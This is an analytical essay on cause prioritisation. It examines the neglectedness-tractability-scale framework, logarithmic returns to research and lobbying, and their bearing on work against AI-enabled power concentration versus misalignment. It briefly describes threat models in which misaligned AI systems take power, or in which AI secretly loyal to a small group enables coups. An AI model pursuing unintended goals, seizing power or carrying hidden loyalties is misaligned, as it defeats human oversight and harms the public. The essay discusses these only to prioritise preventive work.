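# Tractability and diminishing returns in the case for setting AI power concentration aside

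## How neglectedness reasoning works, and the problem it is applied to here

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems to decide which deserve more money and work. Foundations do this when they set budgets, as do individuals when they choose careers. The people who do this most systematically belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited resources.

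People who reason about neglectedness want to know the marginal value of working on a problem, meaning the good that one more dollar or worker would do, given what others already spend. This differs from how bad the problem is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but already pursued so vigorously by governments and the Gates Foundation that a new donor can probably do better elsewhere.

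The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours uses a framework, first created by the funder Coefficient Giving, that splits marginal value into three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is, loosely, how readily the problem yields to effort. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem now receives. People who use the framework generally treat neglectedness as a reason to favour a problem. Sceptics often reply that some problems are neglected because nobody can do anything about them, and that adding people to such a problem is a waste. Both arguments have some force when applied to the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) lets a small group of people gain unchecked power.

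### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours turns each factor into a ratio. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the content is this:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

When the three factors are multiplied together, "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar.

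Suppose that eliminating a hypothetical disease would do 1,000 units of good, so that removing each 1% of it does 10 units. Donors spend $10 million a year on the disease, and a 10% rise in spending would remove 1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 10% rise, so it does 10 units of good. If donors were already spending $100 million a year, with importance and tractability unchanged, the same $1 million would be only a 1% rise. It would remove about 0.1% of the disease and do 1 unit of good.

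Real differences in crowding can be far larger than tenfold. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. Because the numbers vary so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference represents a tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem with 10 full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness, one with 100 gets 8, and one with 1,000 gets 6. If one problem's total is at least four points higher than another's, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that it is the better problem to work on. It treats a gap of three or less as closer to a toss-up.

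The cancelling is algebra and holds for any problem, but the claim that neglectedness is a useful guide is empirical. It rests on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so those who come later find it harder to make a difference. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of resources adds the same amount of good. The headcount accounts for much of how problems rank if tractability is roughly similar across them, but it is a poor guide on its own if tractability varies wildly.

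Cooper (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, complained that the formula conceals its assumption about diminishing returns. Since the middle terms cancel, one could put any quantity above and below the line and get the same answer. Cooper would rather estimate how fast returns diminish separately for each problem than build the assumption into the definitions. He also pointed out that the formula breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because the first contribution is then an infinite percentage increase. A field of a few dozen people is close enough to zero that the ratio depends heavily on who is counted. Counting 60 people rather than 30 halves the field's neglectedness.

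### Two meanings of tractability

80,000 Hours scored tractability qualitatively until 2017, when *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced a new measure, the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. By its estimate, a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy and solve an additional 1% where progress is slow.

In conversation people often mean something else by the word. They mean how much of the problem a given sum of money would solve, whatever others are spending. John Halstead, of the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, adopts this as his definition: tractability is the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. The two definitions come apart as soon as two problems receive different amounts of money:

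- Problem A receives $1 million a year, and a second $1 million would solve 5% of it. That is 5% per doubling and 5% per extra million.
- Problem B receives $100 million a year, and a second $100 million would solve 5% of it. That is 5% per doubling and, on average, 0.05% per extra million.

A and B are equally tractable by 80,000 Hours' measure, but A is a hundred times more tractable by Halstead's. All of that difference comes from current spending, so per-dollar tractability already includes neglectedness.

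Halstead knows this and thinks it is a merit. His objection to the 80,000 Hours version is that anyone who could fill in all three ratios would already know the good done per dollar, and would have no reason to work out neglectedness. The framework is meant for people who do not know it. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, similarly observes that under suitably idealised definitions the product of the three factors equals expected value, but the factors then stop being a rule of thumb, and people probably do not apply them that way in practice.

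Halstead's own version uses a returns curve, which plots total good done against total resources. Neglectedness determines a problem's current position on the curve. Political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination help determine the curve's shape. The method is to rank problems by importance relative to current resources, then check whether the curves differ enough in shape to overturn the ranking.

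A decent reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours is that the separate factors can be easier to estimate than their product. Few people could say what an extra $1,000 would do for AI safety, but more could say roughly how much the world spends on it and guess what doubling that would achieve. The guess about doubling is still the weak point. 80,000 Hours itself describes solvability as typically the hardest of the three factors to score, since it requires a forecast while the other two mostly require measurement.

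In 80,000 Hours' sense of tractability, the phrase "neglected but intractable" describes two separate facts about a problem, one good and one bad, and the formula shows how to weigh them. In the per-dollar sense, the phrase is muddled, because a low score per dollar already takes neglectedness into account. Adding points for neglectedness then counts it twice.

Double counting can also weaken the case for working on a problem. Someone might see that a field has produced few results and conclude that the problem is intractable, even though one would expect few results from thirty people. The small headcount is then counted twice, once as neglectedness and again as intractability. 80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of its framework invites double counting, and gives this as a reason for having a quantitative version. Its definition of tractability is safer in a dispute about neglect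 because it keeps the size of the field out of the estimate of how hard the problem is.

### AI power concentration

AI power concentration means AI enabling a small group of people to gain extreme, unchecked power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three routes to it:

- Power grabs: people use AI to seize control of an existing institution, for example by building military AI systems that secretly answer to them and staging a coup.
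- Economic dominance: a company or a country grows so rich on AI labour that it can sway governments or simply bypass them.
- Interference with what people can know: secrecy, biased AI advisers or large-scale persuasion leave most people unable to see what is happening or to organise against it.

80,000 Hours worries most about the routes in combination, since wealth buys political influence and control of information protects both wealth and influence. In all of them, AI makes people seeking power less dependent on the cooperation of others. Large undertakings have always required many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and anyone who wanted to use an army against a government has needed willing soldiers. A workforce of AI systems would not have to be persuaded in the same way.

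The natural comparison is with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers and users did not intend. In the worst misalignment scenarios, the AI systems themselves take power. In AI power concentration, the systems may do exactly what they are told, and the danger comes from the people instructing them. 80,000 Hours expects many scenarios to involve some of both. It places both problems in its top category, "among the most pressing problems in the world", in its profile of power concentration and in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. They may not be equally important, but because they share a category, a choice between them depends a good deal on tractability and neglectedness.

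### How many people work on each

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce the risk of power concentration, and says that even fewer do so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. The field may well have grown since.

These numbers cover only direct effort. Many lawyers, officials, academics and campaigners work on concentrated power in general, and some of their work would also constrain an AI-enabled version. 80,000 Hours excludes such indirect effort from its neglectedness scores and adjusts for it under solvability, because doubling direct work will achieve less if other groups have already tried the promising approaches. Its standard example is ageing, where most of the progress probably comes from biomedical researchers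 working on other problems. The figure of a few dozen may therefore be an accurate count of specialists and still understate the total relevant effort. The size of the understatement depends on how much ordinary constitutional and antitrust work would still apply in a world of AI workforces, which nobody has measured.

The number of people working on misalignment is harder to estimate, because people disagree about which work counts. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They added that much of the remaining safety work serves the same end less directly. A commenter on the post thought this too bleak and estimated that probably a few hundred people do what the commenter would call direct alignment work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic,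 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a column for Bloomberg, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which also suggests a few hundred. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the highest estimate, that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. That total covers every major AI risk, including power concentration, so it is best treated as an upper limit for misalignment.

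These counts are all estimates, so the figures below are only illustrative. Suppose 30 people work on AI power concentration, which is a low reading of "a few dozen", and 1,000 work on misalignment, which is between the few hundred of the narrow counts and the few thousand of the broad one. One more person would then increase the effort on power concentration by 3.3%, or the effort on misalignment by 0.1%. The first increase is about 33 times the second.

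The factor of 33 is a rough estimate. It falls to 5 if 60 people work on power concentration and 300 on misalignment, and rises to 125 if the counts are 24 and 3,000. Some people also work on both problems, since an audit that checks an AI system for hidden objectives can catch a loyalty that a human planted as well as a goal that nobody intended. Still, power concentration is the more neglected problem on every plausible reading of the counts, usually by a wide margin. On 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a problem with 30 people working on it scores about nine points for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 scores six. If the two problems were otherwise equal, that three-point lead would fall just inside what 80,000 Hours regards as a close call, so a thirtyfold difference in headcount is not decisive by itself.

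### Two arguments from the same headcount

The case for setting AI power concentration aside runs as follows.

1. Few people work on AI power concentration.
2. Few people work on it because little can be done about it.
3. So one more person who works on it will achieve little.

This argument has some merit, and 80,000 Hours concedes its general form when it says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Ageing is again an example. Few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists believe the task is very hard. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that power concentration is too hard to stop among the main objections to working on it, but concludes that nobody can tell yet.

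The argument from diminishing returns starts from the same premise and arrives at nearly the opposite place.

1. Few people work on AI power concentration.
2. The first people to work on a problem take its best opportunities, so each newcomer tends to achieve less than the one before.
3. So one more person will achieve more on AI power concentration than on a crowded problem of similar importance and tractability.

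That conclusion depends on "similar tractability", which the sceptic denies, so the argument from diminishing returns cannot refute the sceptic on its own. The argument also assumes that returns are already diminishing in a field of only thirty people. 80,000 Hours thinks that diminishing returns are the norm but allows that returns might increase at very small scales.

The second premise of the sceptic's argument is that little can be done about the problem and that this explains why so few people are working on it. That explanation holds only if people considered the problem, judged it hopeless and worked on something else. But neglect can have other causes, such as society placing little value on those who would benefit, which is how 80,000 Hours explains the neglect of future generations.

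The word "little" can be read in two ways. If it means that one more person would solve only a small share of the problem, then, granted the problem's importance, the premise already contains the conclusion, and the remark about how few people work on it adds nothing. If it means that doubling the effort would solve only a small share, the conclusion does not yet follow, because one more person is a far larger step towards doubling a field of 30 than a field of 1,000. To get from there to "achieve little", the sceptic has to show, on grounds other than headcount, that AI power concentration is less tractable than misalignment by enough to cancel the difference in headcount.

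## Why returns are assumed to be logarithmic

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the total resources put into a problem adds the same amount of good, so marginal value is inversely proportional to that total. The thousandth person-year of work does about a tenth as much good as the hundredth. Other things being equal, if one problem has thirty times as many people working on it as another, one more person achieves thirty times as much on the problem with fewer people.

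Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, defended the curve in a series of posts for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. He derived it both for a single problem that nobody knows how to solve and for a whole field of problems, then looked for it in data on science and industry. He calls it a law only in the sense that it is a good first approximation, like Moore's law, which describes the steady exponential improvement of computer chips.

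### A single problem of unknown difficulty

The derivation in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* applies to problems where nobody can estimate the work required even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop is a different kind of problem because, although it is also hard, an analyst could estimate the cost fairly well.

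Cotton-Barratt assumes that such a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in resources. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem, so the true returns curve is a single step. Since nobody knows where the step is, the expected returns curve is smooth, and its shape depends on what one believes about D.

By ignorance of D, he means being unsure even of its order of magnitude. As a rough test, he suggests that one should not be more than 30% confident, for any amount X, that D lies between X and 10X. A belief that passes this test is spread out on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. He approximates it as log-uniform, meaning flat on that scale, between a lower limit x, where the problem could first plausibly be solved, and an upper limit y. D is then as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000, although the second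 range is a hundred times wider.

The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then the fraction of the logarithmic range that z has covered:

- Chance of success by z = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Differentiating this gives the chance that one more unit of resources solves the problem:

- Marginal chance of success at z = 1 ÷ (zw), where w = ln(y/x)

Suppose the difficulty could be anything from 10 to 100,000 person-years. That range covers four factors of ten, each with a probability of 25%, so the belief passes the 30% test. Here w is ln(10,000), or about 9.21. Doubling the effort adds ln(2) ÷ 9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success, whether the total goes from 20 to 40 person-years or from 20,000 to 40,000. One more person-year has a 0.36% chance of solving the problem when the total is 30, which is 33 times the 0.011% chance when the total is 1,000.

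Those are the chances as someone would judge them before any work began. If people have already spent 1,000 person-years and the problem remains unsolved, they have learned that D is more than 1,000, provided they would have recognised a solution. Cotton-Barratt handles this by cutting off the part of the range below z and scaling up the rest:

- Marginal chance of success at z, given failure so far = 1 ÷ (z(ln y − ln z))

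In the example, the chance at 30 person-years rises slightly, to 0.41%, while the chance at 1,000 doubles to 0.022%, so the ratio between them falls from 33 to about 19. The chance at 1,000 doubles because failure up to that point has ruled out half of the logarithmic range, and all the probability is now in the other half. The chance at 30 rises only slightly because failure up to that point has ruled out about an eighth of the range.

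The fall to 19 depends on assuming a firm upper limit on difficulty. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of very high difficulties. With it, the marginal chance after failure is α ÷ z, where α is a constant that sets the tail's thickness, and the ratio returns to 33. He finds an upper limit easier to guess than α, which is a reason of convenience for using one. So two reasonable ways of representing the same ignorance give bonuses for neglect that differ by a factor of almost two, though both bonuses are large.

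In both versions, failure is also evidence only about D. In practice, a failed attempt may only show that the approach was bad. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) formally models a problem-solver who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Because failure could mean either a bad idea or a hard problem, the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If that is right, a small field that has tried a handful of approaches without success has learned rather little about how hard its problem is.

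### From a chance of success to the value of one more person

Few people will do the final work that solves a problem, so most early work matters because it brings the solution forward. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) therefore asks how much sooner the solution comes if someone adds a unit of work now. If the field will be doing 50 person-years of work a year when it finally succeeds, an extra person-year today brings success forward by a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. This also answers the objection that the formulas give fusion some chance of being solved this afternoon, since an extra $100 can bring the date forward without solving fusion today.

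For a single funder choosing between research now and research in a year, the benefit of an extra dollar now is kB ÷ z. B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is total spending so far, and k is a constant that reflects how likely a solution is within reach. If the problem may be impossible, k must also include the probability that it is solvable. Cotton-Barratt points out that B, 1/z and k correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability. He had not set out to reproduce this three-factor framework, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is robust.

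The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1/z comes from the belief about D, which Cotton-Barratt made flat on a logarithmic scale partly because flatness is easy to work with. The match does show that anyone who treats headcount as a guide to marginal value relies on something close to that belief. His derivation at least makes explicit the assumption about diminishing returns that Cooper thought the three-factor formula concealed.

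When other funders are also active, his simplified formula becomes pB ÷ (R ln(y/z)), where R is what everyone now spends in a year and p is the probability of success by the time the total reaches y. For fusion, he tries $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current level. This gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar, which he offers as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

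Using R in place of z makes the formula easier to apply, because people usually count who works on a problem today and seldom add up all the work ever done on it. The illustrative headcounts of 30 for AI power concentration and 1,000 for misalignment count current workers. The two measures agree if both fields have grown exponentially at the same rate, since past work is then the same multiple of current work in each. A younger field that has grown faster will have accumulated less work relative to its headcount.

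Applying the calculation to AI power concentration raises a more serious difficulty. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a solvable problem will probably be solved eventually, so that extra work mainly speeds things up, and that a solution is worth as much in one year as in another. But a safeguard against a coup is worth little once the coup has succeeded. With such a deadline, the value of extra work depends on the chance that total effort passes D in time, so the z in 1 ÷ (zw) should be the total the field will have reached by the deadline, however small the field is now. Suppose that total will be 500 person-years for power concentration and 5,000 for misalignment. Given the same belief about D for both, an extra person-year would be worth ten times as much in power concentration, whatever the ratio is today. The advantage of joining the smaller field early is therefore smaller if that field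 is expected to catch up.

Cotton-Barratt himself lists some situations in which uncertainty about difficulty does not lead to logarithmic returns. One is a problem that is known to need a minimum amount of work. If solving it takes a predictable 1,000 units of routine work on top of a part that nobody understands, then D cannot be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. Another is a problem with a known but slow solution. If a repetitive method would certainly work but takes 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at 100,000, and only the chance of finding a shortcut is spread out below it. A safeguard that needs new legislation may resemble the first kind of problem, since drafting a bill and getting it through a legislature takes a lot of work however clever the idea behind it. The first thirty person-years would then almost certainly not be enough by themselves.

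The derivation also assumes that we do not know how hard a problem is. Someone who thinks AI power concentration is close to hopeless, however, puts most of the probability on very high values of D. The model gives them no reason to change their mind, but it does make clear what they would need to defend, which is the claim that D is probably very high.

### A field of many problems

In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt turns from single problems to fields. A single problem has logarithmic returns only in expectation, because the actual benefit arrives all at once. A field contains many problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit, and he argues that its actual returns will be roughly logarithmic as well. He assumes the following:

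- The problems are one-off and not too similar to one another.
- Their difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- The size of a problem's benefit has no significant correlation with its difficulty.
- No single problem is worth far more than the next most valuable one.

If a field has ten problems that take 10 person-years each, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000, then the easiest ten take 100 person-years in total, the middle ten take 1,000 and the hardest ten take 10,000. If every solution does the same amount of good, each batch does as much good as the one before it but takes ten times as much work, so returns are logarithmic.

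Logarithmic returns depend heavily on the assumption about how a problem's difficulty correlates with its value. If each 1,000-year problem were worth ten times as much as a 100-year problem, and each 100-year problem ten times as much as a 10-year one, a person-year would do the same good in every batch and returns would not diminish. If the easiest problems were also the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt says they sometimes are, returns would diminish faster than logarithmically. The model also assumes that no single problem dominates. When one solution is worth more than all the others together, the field's returns jump when someone finds it, and Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the model of a single problem.

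Returns also depend on the order in which people tackle the problems, and Cotton-Barratt considers three orders:

- Optimal selection: people start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, for which they need to know both.
- Difficulty-based selection: people start with the easiest problem, for which they need to know only the difficulties.
- Naive selection: people know neither, and work on every problem in parallel with equal resources.

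Real researchers have partial knowledge, so he expects their results to fall between those of optimal and naive selection. Optimal selection gives roughly logarithmic returns by the same argument as difficulty-based selection, since the ratios of benefit to cost also range over several orders of magnitude. Naive selection distorts the curve because, as people solve the easier problems, they concentrate the same effort on fewer remaining ones, which partly offsets the increasing difficulty.

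He measured the distortion in a spreadsheet of 100 problems of equal benefit. The first had a difficulty of 1 and each later one was 5% more difficult than the last, so the hardest had a difficulty of about 125. The total difficulty is about 2,610. His post gives 2,484, which is the sum for only the first 99 problems. The error doesn't affect his comparisons, which use only 200, 1,000 and 2,000 units of resources and come out the same when recalculated. The table shows the factor by which marginal value falls as total spending rises.

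| Rise in total spending | Logarithmic returns | Easiest problem first | All problems in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 | about 4 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The column for parallel work is Cotton-Barratt's. The column for solving the easiest problem first follows from the difficulty of the next unsolved problem, which is 10.9 after 200 units, 49.6 after 1,000 and 98.1 after 2,000. Solving the easiest first stays close to a logarithmic curve throughout. Parallel work departs from the curve mainly towards the end, when people have solved 81 of the 100 problems. With 200 problems in the spreadsheet instead of 100, marginal returns fall by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, almost what logarithmic returns would give.

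Cotton-Barratt doubts that the distortion matters much in practice. Researchers in a growing field usually find new questions faster than they answer old ones, and he can think of few exceptions. One is the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematics project with a definite end. He accepts that the approximation can break down near the end of a field, and also near the beginning, where returns may diminish more slowly. A field of a few dozen people is presumably near its beginning.

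### Evidence from research and industry

Nobody can observe a returns curve directly, because that would require running the same field several times with different budgets. Cotton-Barratt uses an indirect test in *The law of logarithmic returns*. If each doubling of resources yields the same number of discoveries, and resources double every fifteen years, then discoveries should arrive at the same rate in every fifteen-year period. Output should therefore grow linearly when resources grow exponentially.

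The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already made this argument in reverse, in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that "first-rate" scientific discoveries accumulate linearly while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. He attributed this to the limits of scientific instruments. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after his own model had led him to search for logarithmic returns, so the two arguments are at least independent.

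The result depends on what counts as a discovery. *Rousseau's law* (Furner, 2002), a query to a mailing list on the measurement of science, quotes a summary of Rescher's scheme in which "important" work grows as the square root of all work. A square root grows much faster than a logarithm, so counting important discoveries would give a different returns curve from counting first-rate ones in the same science.

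Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the idea on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring returns by the number of first-rate contributors. The data fit a logarithmic law except in each discipline's early phases, where a square root fits better. But the relation between manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated a good deal, and returns to mathematics were constant or even increasing when measured by new formulas, theorems and axioms. Cotton-Barratt, who cites this work, is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

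The numbers for drug development are cleaner. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that US regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010. Over the sixty years to 2010, approvals per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt's law predicts this pattern, in which budgets grow exponentially while the number of approvals each year stays steady. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients.

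Approvals are a crude measure of benefit, since most new drugs help patients only slightly more than existing ones, while the mRNA vaccines against COVID helped billions of people. Scannell also doubts that drug companies are simply running out of ideas. As patents expire, cheap generic drugs accumulate, and a new drug has to do better than all of them to be worth selling. Companies therefore move on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests poorly predict what will work in patients. This still produces diminishing returns, but through a mechanism peculiar to the drug industry, so it gives little reason to expect the same curve in AI policy.

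Experience curves measure unit cost, which in many industries falls by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a product that costs $100 to make will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Cotton-Barratt needs two more assumptions to derive this from logarithmic returns. The first is that the effort spent on learning is proportional to production. The second is that the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost alone cut it to a quarter together. The number of breakthroughs is then logarithmic in production, and the cost follows a power law.

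A similar choice of scale affects the data on crops. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes how the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries. Crop research grew by a factor of between 6 and 24, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year and corn yields at about 3%, with some sign of decline. Returns look roughly logarithmic if each 1% gain counts as one discovery, but they diminish more slowly if measured in bushels, because 1% of a large harvest is more than 1% of a small one.

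Cotton-Barratt's remaining example is quality of life, which surveys suggest rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. He explains this the same way he explains returns to research: people buy the cheapest large improvements first, such as clean drinking water, and buy mansions later. The pattern is well known, but it concerns households spending money on themselves, which is quite different from a group trying to solve a shared problem.

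*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyses Bloom's data on the whole US economy to estimate the returns to research effort, which is the percentage growth in productivity that goes with each 1% of growth in research inputs. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had put the figure at about 0.32, and a more elaborate statistical model gave about 0.25. At 0.25, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 19%. Each 19% gain is larger in absolute terms than the last, so this is a power law too. The returns are logarithmic only if one values the logarithm of productivity, as someone might who thinks that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption.

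Erdil and colleagues also found a problem that affects most of the evidence above. Research inputs and productivity both climbed steadily for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, but two series rising together is weak evidence that one drives the other. The researchers could not statistically rule out that research inputs, as Bloom measured them, had no effect on productivity. They conclude that people who think research drives productivity must have other reasons for thinking so, not that research is useless. Cotton-Barratt's test has the same weakness. If returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing budgets should produce a steady flow of discoveries, but the same pattern would appear if discoveries came at a steady rate for some other reason and the extra money were wasted.

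The data make it hard to believe that returns to research are constant, because spending has grown enormously without a proportional increase in results. But they do not show that returns follow a logarithmic curve rather than another curve that flattens at a similar rate.

### Does the law extend to lobbying?

Much of the work on AI power concentration falls outside research, including efforts to persuade legislators, regulators and companies to accept limits on what they can do with AI. Cotton-Barratt names "lobbying for a range of related policy changes" as one of the areas his law might cover. He is more tentative in his overview of the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, where he writes that the methods apply to one-off projects of unknown difficulty, "perhaps including political lobbying".

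His examples are scientific discoveries, drugs, production costs and quality of life, and he offers no data on lobbying. To extend the claim to other fields, he uses a theoretical model to identify which features of a field produce logarithmic returns, and predicts the same curve wherever those features are present. This is a sensible argument, but it requires checking each feature, and lobbying has only some of them.

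Policy changes seem likely to vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, since clarifying one line of guidance is far easier than passing a major statute, but there is little direct evidence for this. Lincoln, of Claremont McKenna College, found that firms' spending on lobbying follows a power law, with a few firms spending vastly more than the rest. But a firm's lobbying budget depends on its size and on what it stands to gain, and may not reflect how hard its aims are to achieve.

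The assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated looks doubtful. A rule that would seriously limit a powerful company or government threatens more people than a weaker rule would, and they will fight harder to stop it. If the most valuable reforms are also the hardest, returns to lobbying diminish more slowly than logarithmically, and being early in the field is worth less.

One success can also outweigh everything else a campaign achieves. *The Market for Political Influence* cites an estimate that a coalition of multinational companies spent $282 million lobbying for the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 and saved $88.6 billion in tax, a return of more than $300 per dollar. The example is extreme, and the money went to the companies rather than the public. Still, a binding limit on the military use of AI could similarly account for most of the benefits of a campaign against power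 concentration. For such a field, Cotton-Barratt himself recommends using the model of a single problem.

That model also fits lobbying badly because opponents can spend more to defeat a law, and a legislature can repeal it after it passes. A theorem stays proved, and D does not go up because somebody would rather the theorem were false. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review of the evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively concludes that groups which lobby more than their adversaries are slightly more likely to win, and that a dollar spent against a proposal goes further than a dollar spent for it. The author rates the evidence as considerably worse in quality than in other areas of social science.

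If opponents' spending matters, a campaign's own size is a poor guide to its marginal value. Suppose, for illustration, that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the lobbyists on an issue. Against 1,000 opposing lobbyists, adding one lobbyist raises a side's chance by about 0.09 percentage points, whether it starts with 30 or 60. If returns were logarithmic, a lobbyist added to the side with 60 would achieve only half as much as one added to the side with 30.

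Returns can also depend on factors other than the number of people working on a problem. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* estimated what American universities gained by lobbying for earmarks, which are grants that Congress directs to named recipients. Universities without a representative on either of the congressional committees that allocate the money gained approximately nothing. Those represented on the Senate committee gained about $11 to $17 for each dollar spent, and those on the House committee about $20 to $36. These are average returns to universities seeking money for themselves, so they do not show how returns change as spending increases. They suggest, however, that a lobbyist deciding where to work should find out who can get a hearing before counting who else is in the field.

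Some of the work on AI power concentration is closer to Cotton-Barratt's examples. Learning to detect a hidden loyalty in an AI system, for instance, is a research problem of unknown difficulty, and once someone solves it, they can share the answer. Steeply diminishing returns and a large bonus for neglect are reasonable starting assumptions for that work. Assuming the same for the political work relies on an untested analogy with research.

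## What other returns curves imply for AI power concentration

Suppose that AI power concentration and misalignment are equally important, and that one more worker would do as much good on either if the two fields were the same size. If 30 people work on power concentration and 1,000 on misalignment, logarithmic returns mean that an extra worker does 33 times as much good on power concentration. If returns diminish more slowly, the advantage is smaller, and if returns increase, the extra worker does more good in the larger field.

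### The break-even ratio

The simplest curves to compare are isoelastic, which means that marginal value depends on resources in this way:

- Marginal value at resources R = c ÷ R^η

The constant c sets how much good an extra worker does in a field of a given size, and η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish. When η is 1, returns are logarithmic and each doubling of resources halves marginal value. When η is 0.5, total good grows as the square root of resources, and each doubling cuts marginal value by 29%. When η is 0, returns are linear and marginal value stays constant. When η is negative, returns increase.

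If c and η are the same for both problems, an extra worker is (1,000 ÷ 30)^η times as valuable on power concentration. A sceptic who thinks power concentration is harder can give it a lower c. The break-even ratio is (1,000 ÷ 30)^η, because the two jobs are equally valuable when c is lower by that factor.

| Returns curve | η | 30 people against 1,000 | 60 against 300 | 24 against 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
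| Logarithmic | 1 | 33 | 5 | 125 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Slower than square root | 0.375 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of resources | −1 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

The last two columns replace the illustrative headcounts with the low and high estimates for the real fields. On the square-root curve, the break-even ratio for the real fields could be anywhere from 2.2 to 11. The headcounts are rough, but errors in them matter less when η is close to zero.

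The table compares how hard the two problems would be at equal size, whereas 80,000 Hours measures tractability at each field's current size. On that measure, the break-even ratio for fields of 30 and 1,000 people is 33 whatever the returns curve, because the formula multiplies tractability by neglectedness. But unless returns are logarithmic, a field's size affects its tractability score. With square-root returns, a 1% increase in resources solves 5.8 times less of the problem at 30 people than at 1,000, even if the problems are identical. The threshold of 33 therefore applies to an estimate that doubling the work on power concentration would achieve ten times less than doubling the work on misalignment, while the table's thresholds apply to an estimate that power concentration would be ten times harder at any given size.

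Estimating tractability from a whole doubling introduces a smaller error. A comment on *Against neglectedness* gives an example in which villagers have each received $2,000, which provides 9 units of wellbeing. A total of $3,000 would provide 12 units, $4,000 would provide 14, and $5,000 would provide 15 and solve the problem. A doubling adds 5 units, so under the three-factor formula an extra $1,000 adds half of that, or 2.5. The real gain is 3, because the first half of the doubling does more good than the second. This method understates marginal value by 31% with logarithmic returns and by 17% with square-root returns. The error largely cancels when someone compares two problems using the same method.

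### Where isoelastic curves come from

Returns are isoelastic if people take the best opportunities first and the quality of opportunities follows a power law. Suppose a field has 10 person-years of work available that would do at least 100 units of good per person-year, 40 that would do at least 50, and 160 that would do at least 25. The next person-year then does 100 units of good after 10 person-years of work, 50 after 40, and 25 after 160. Marginal value halves each time total work quadruples, which is the square-root curve.

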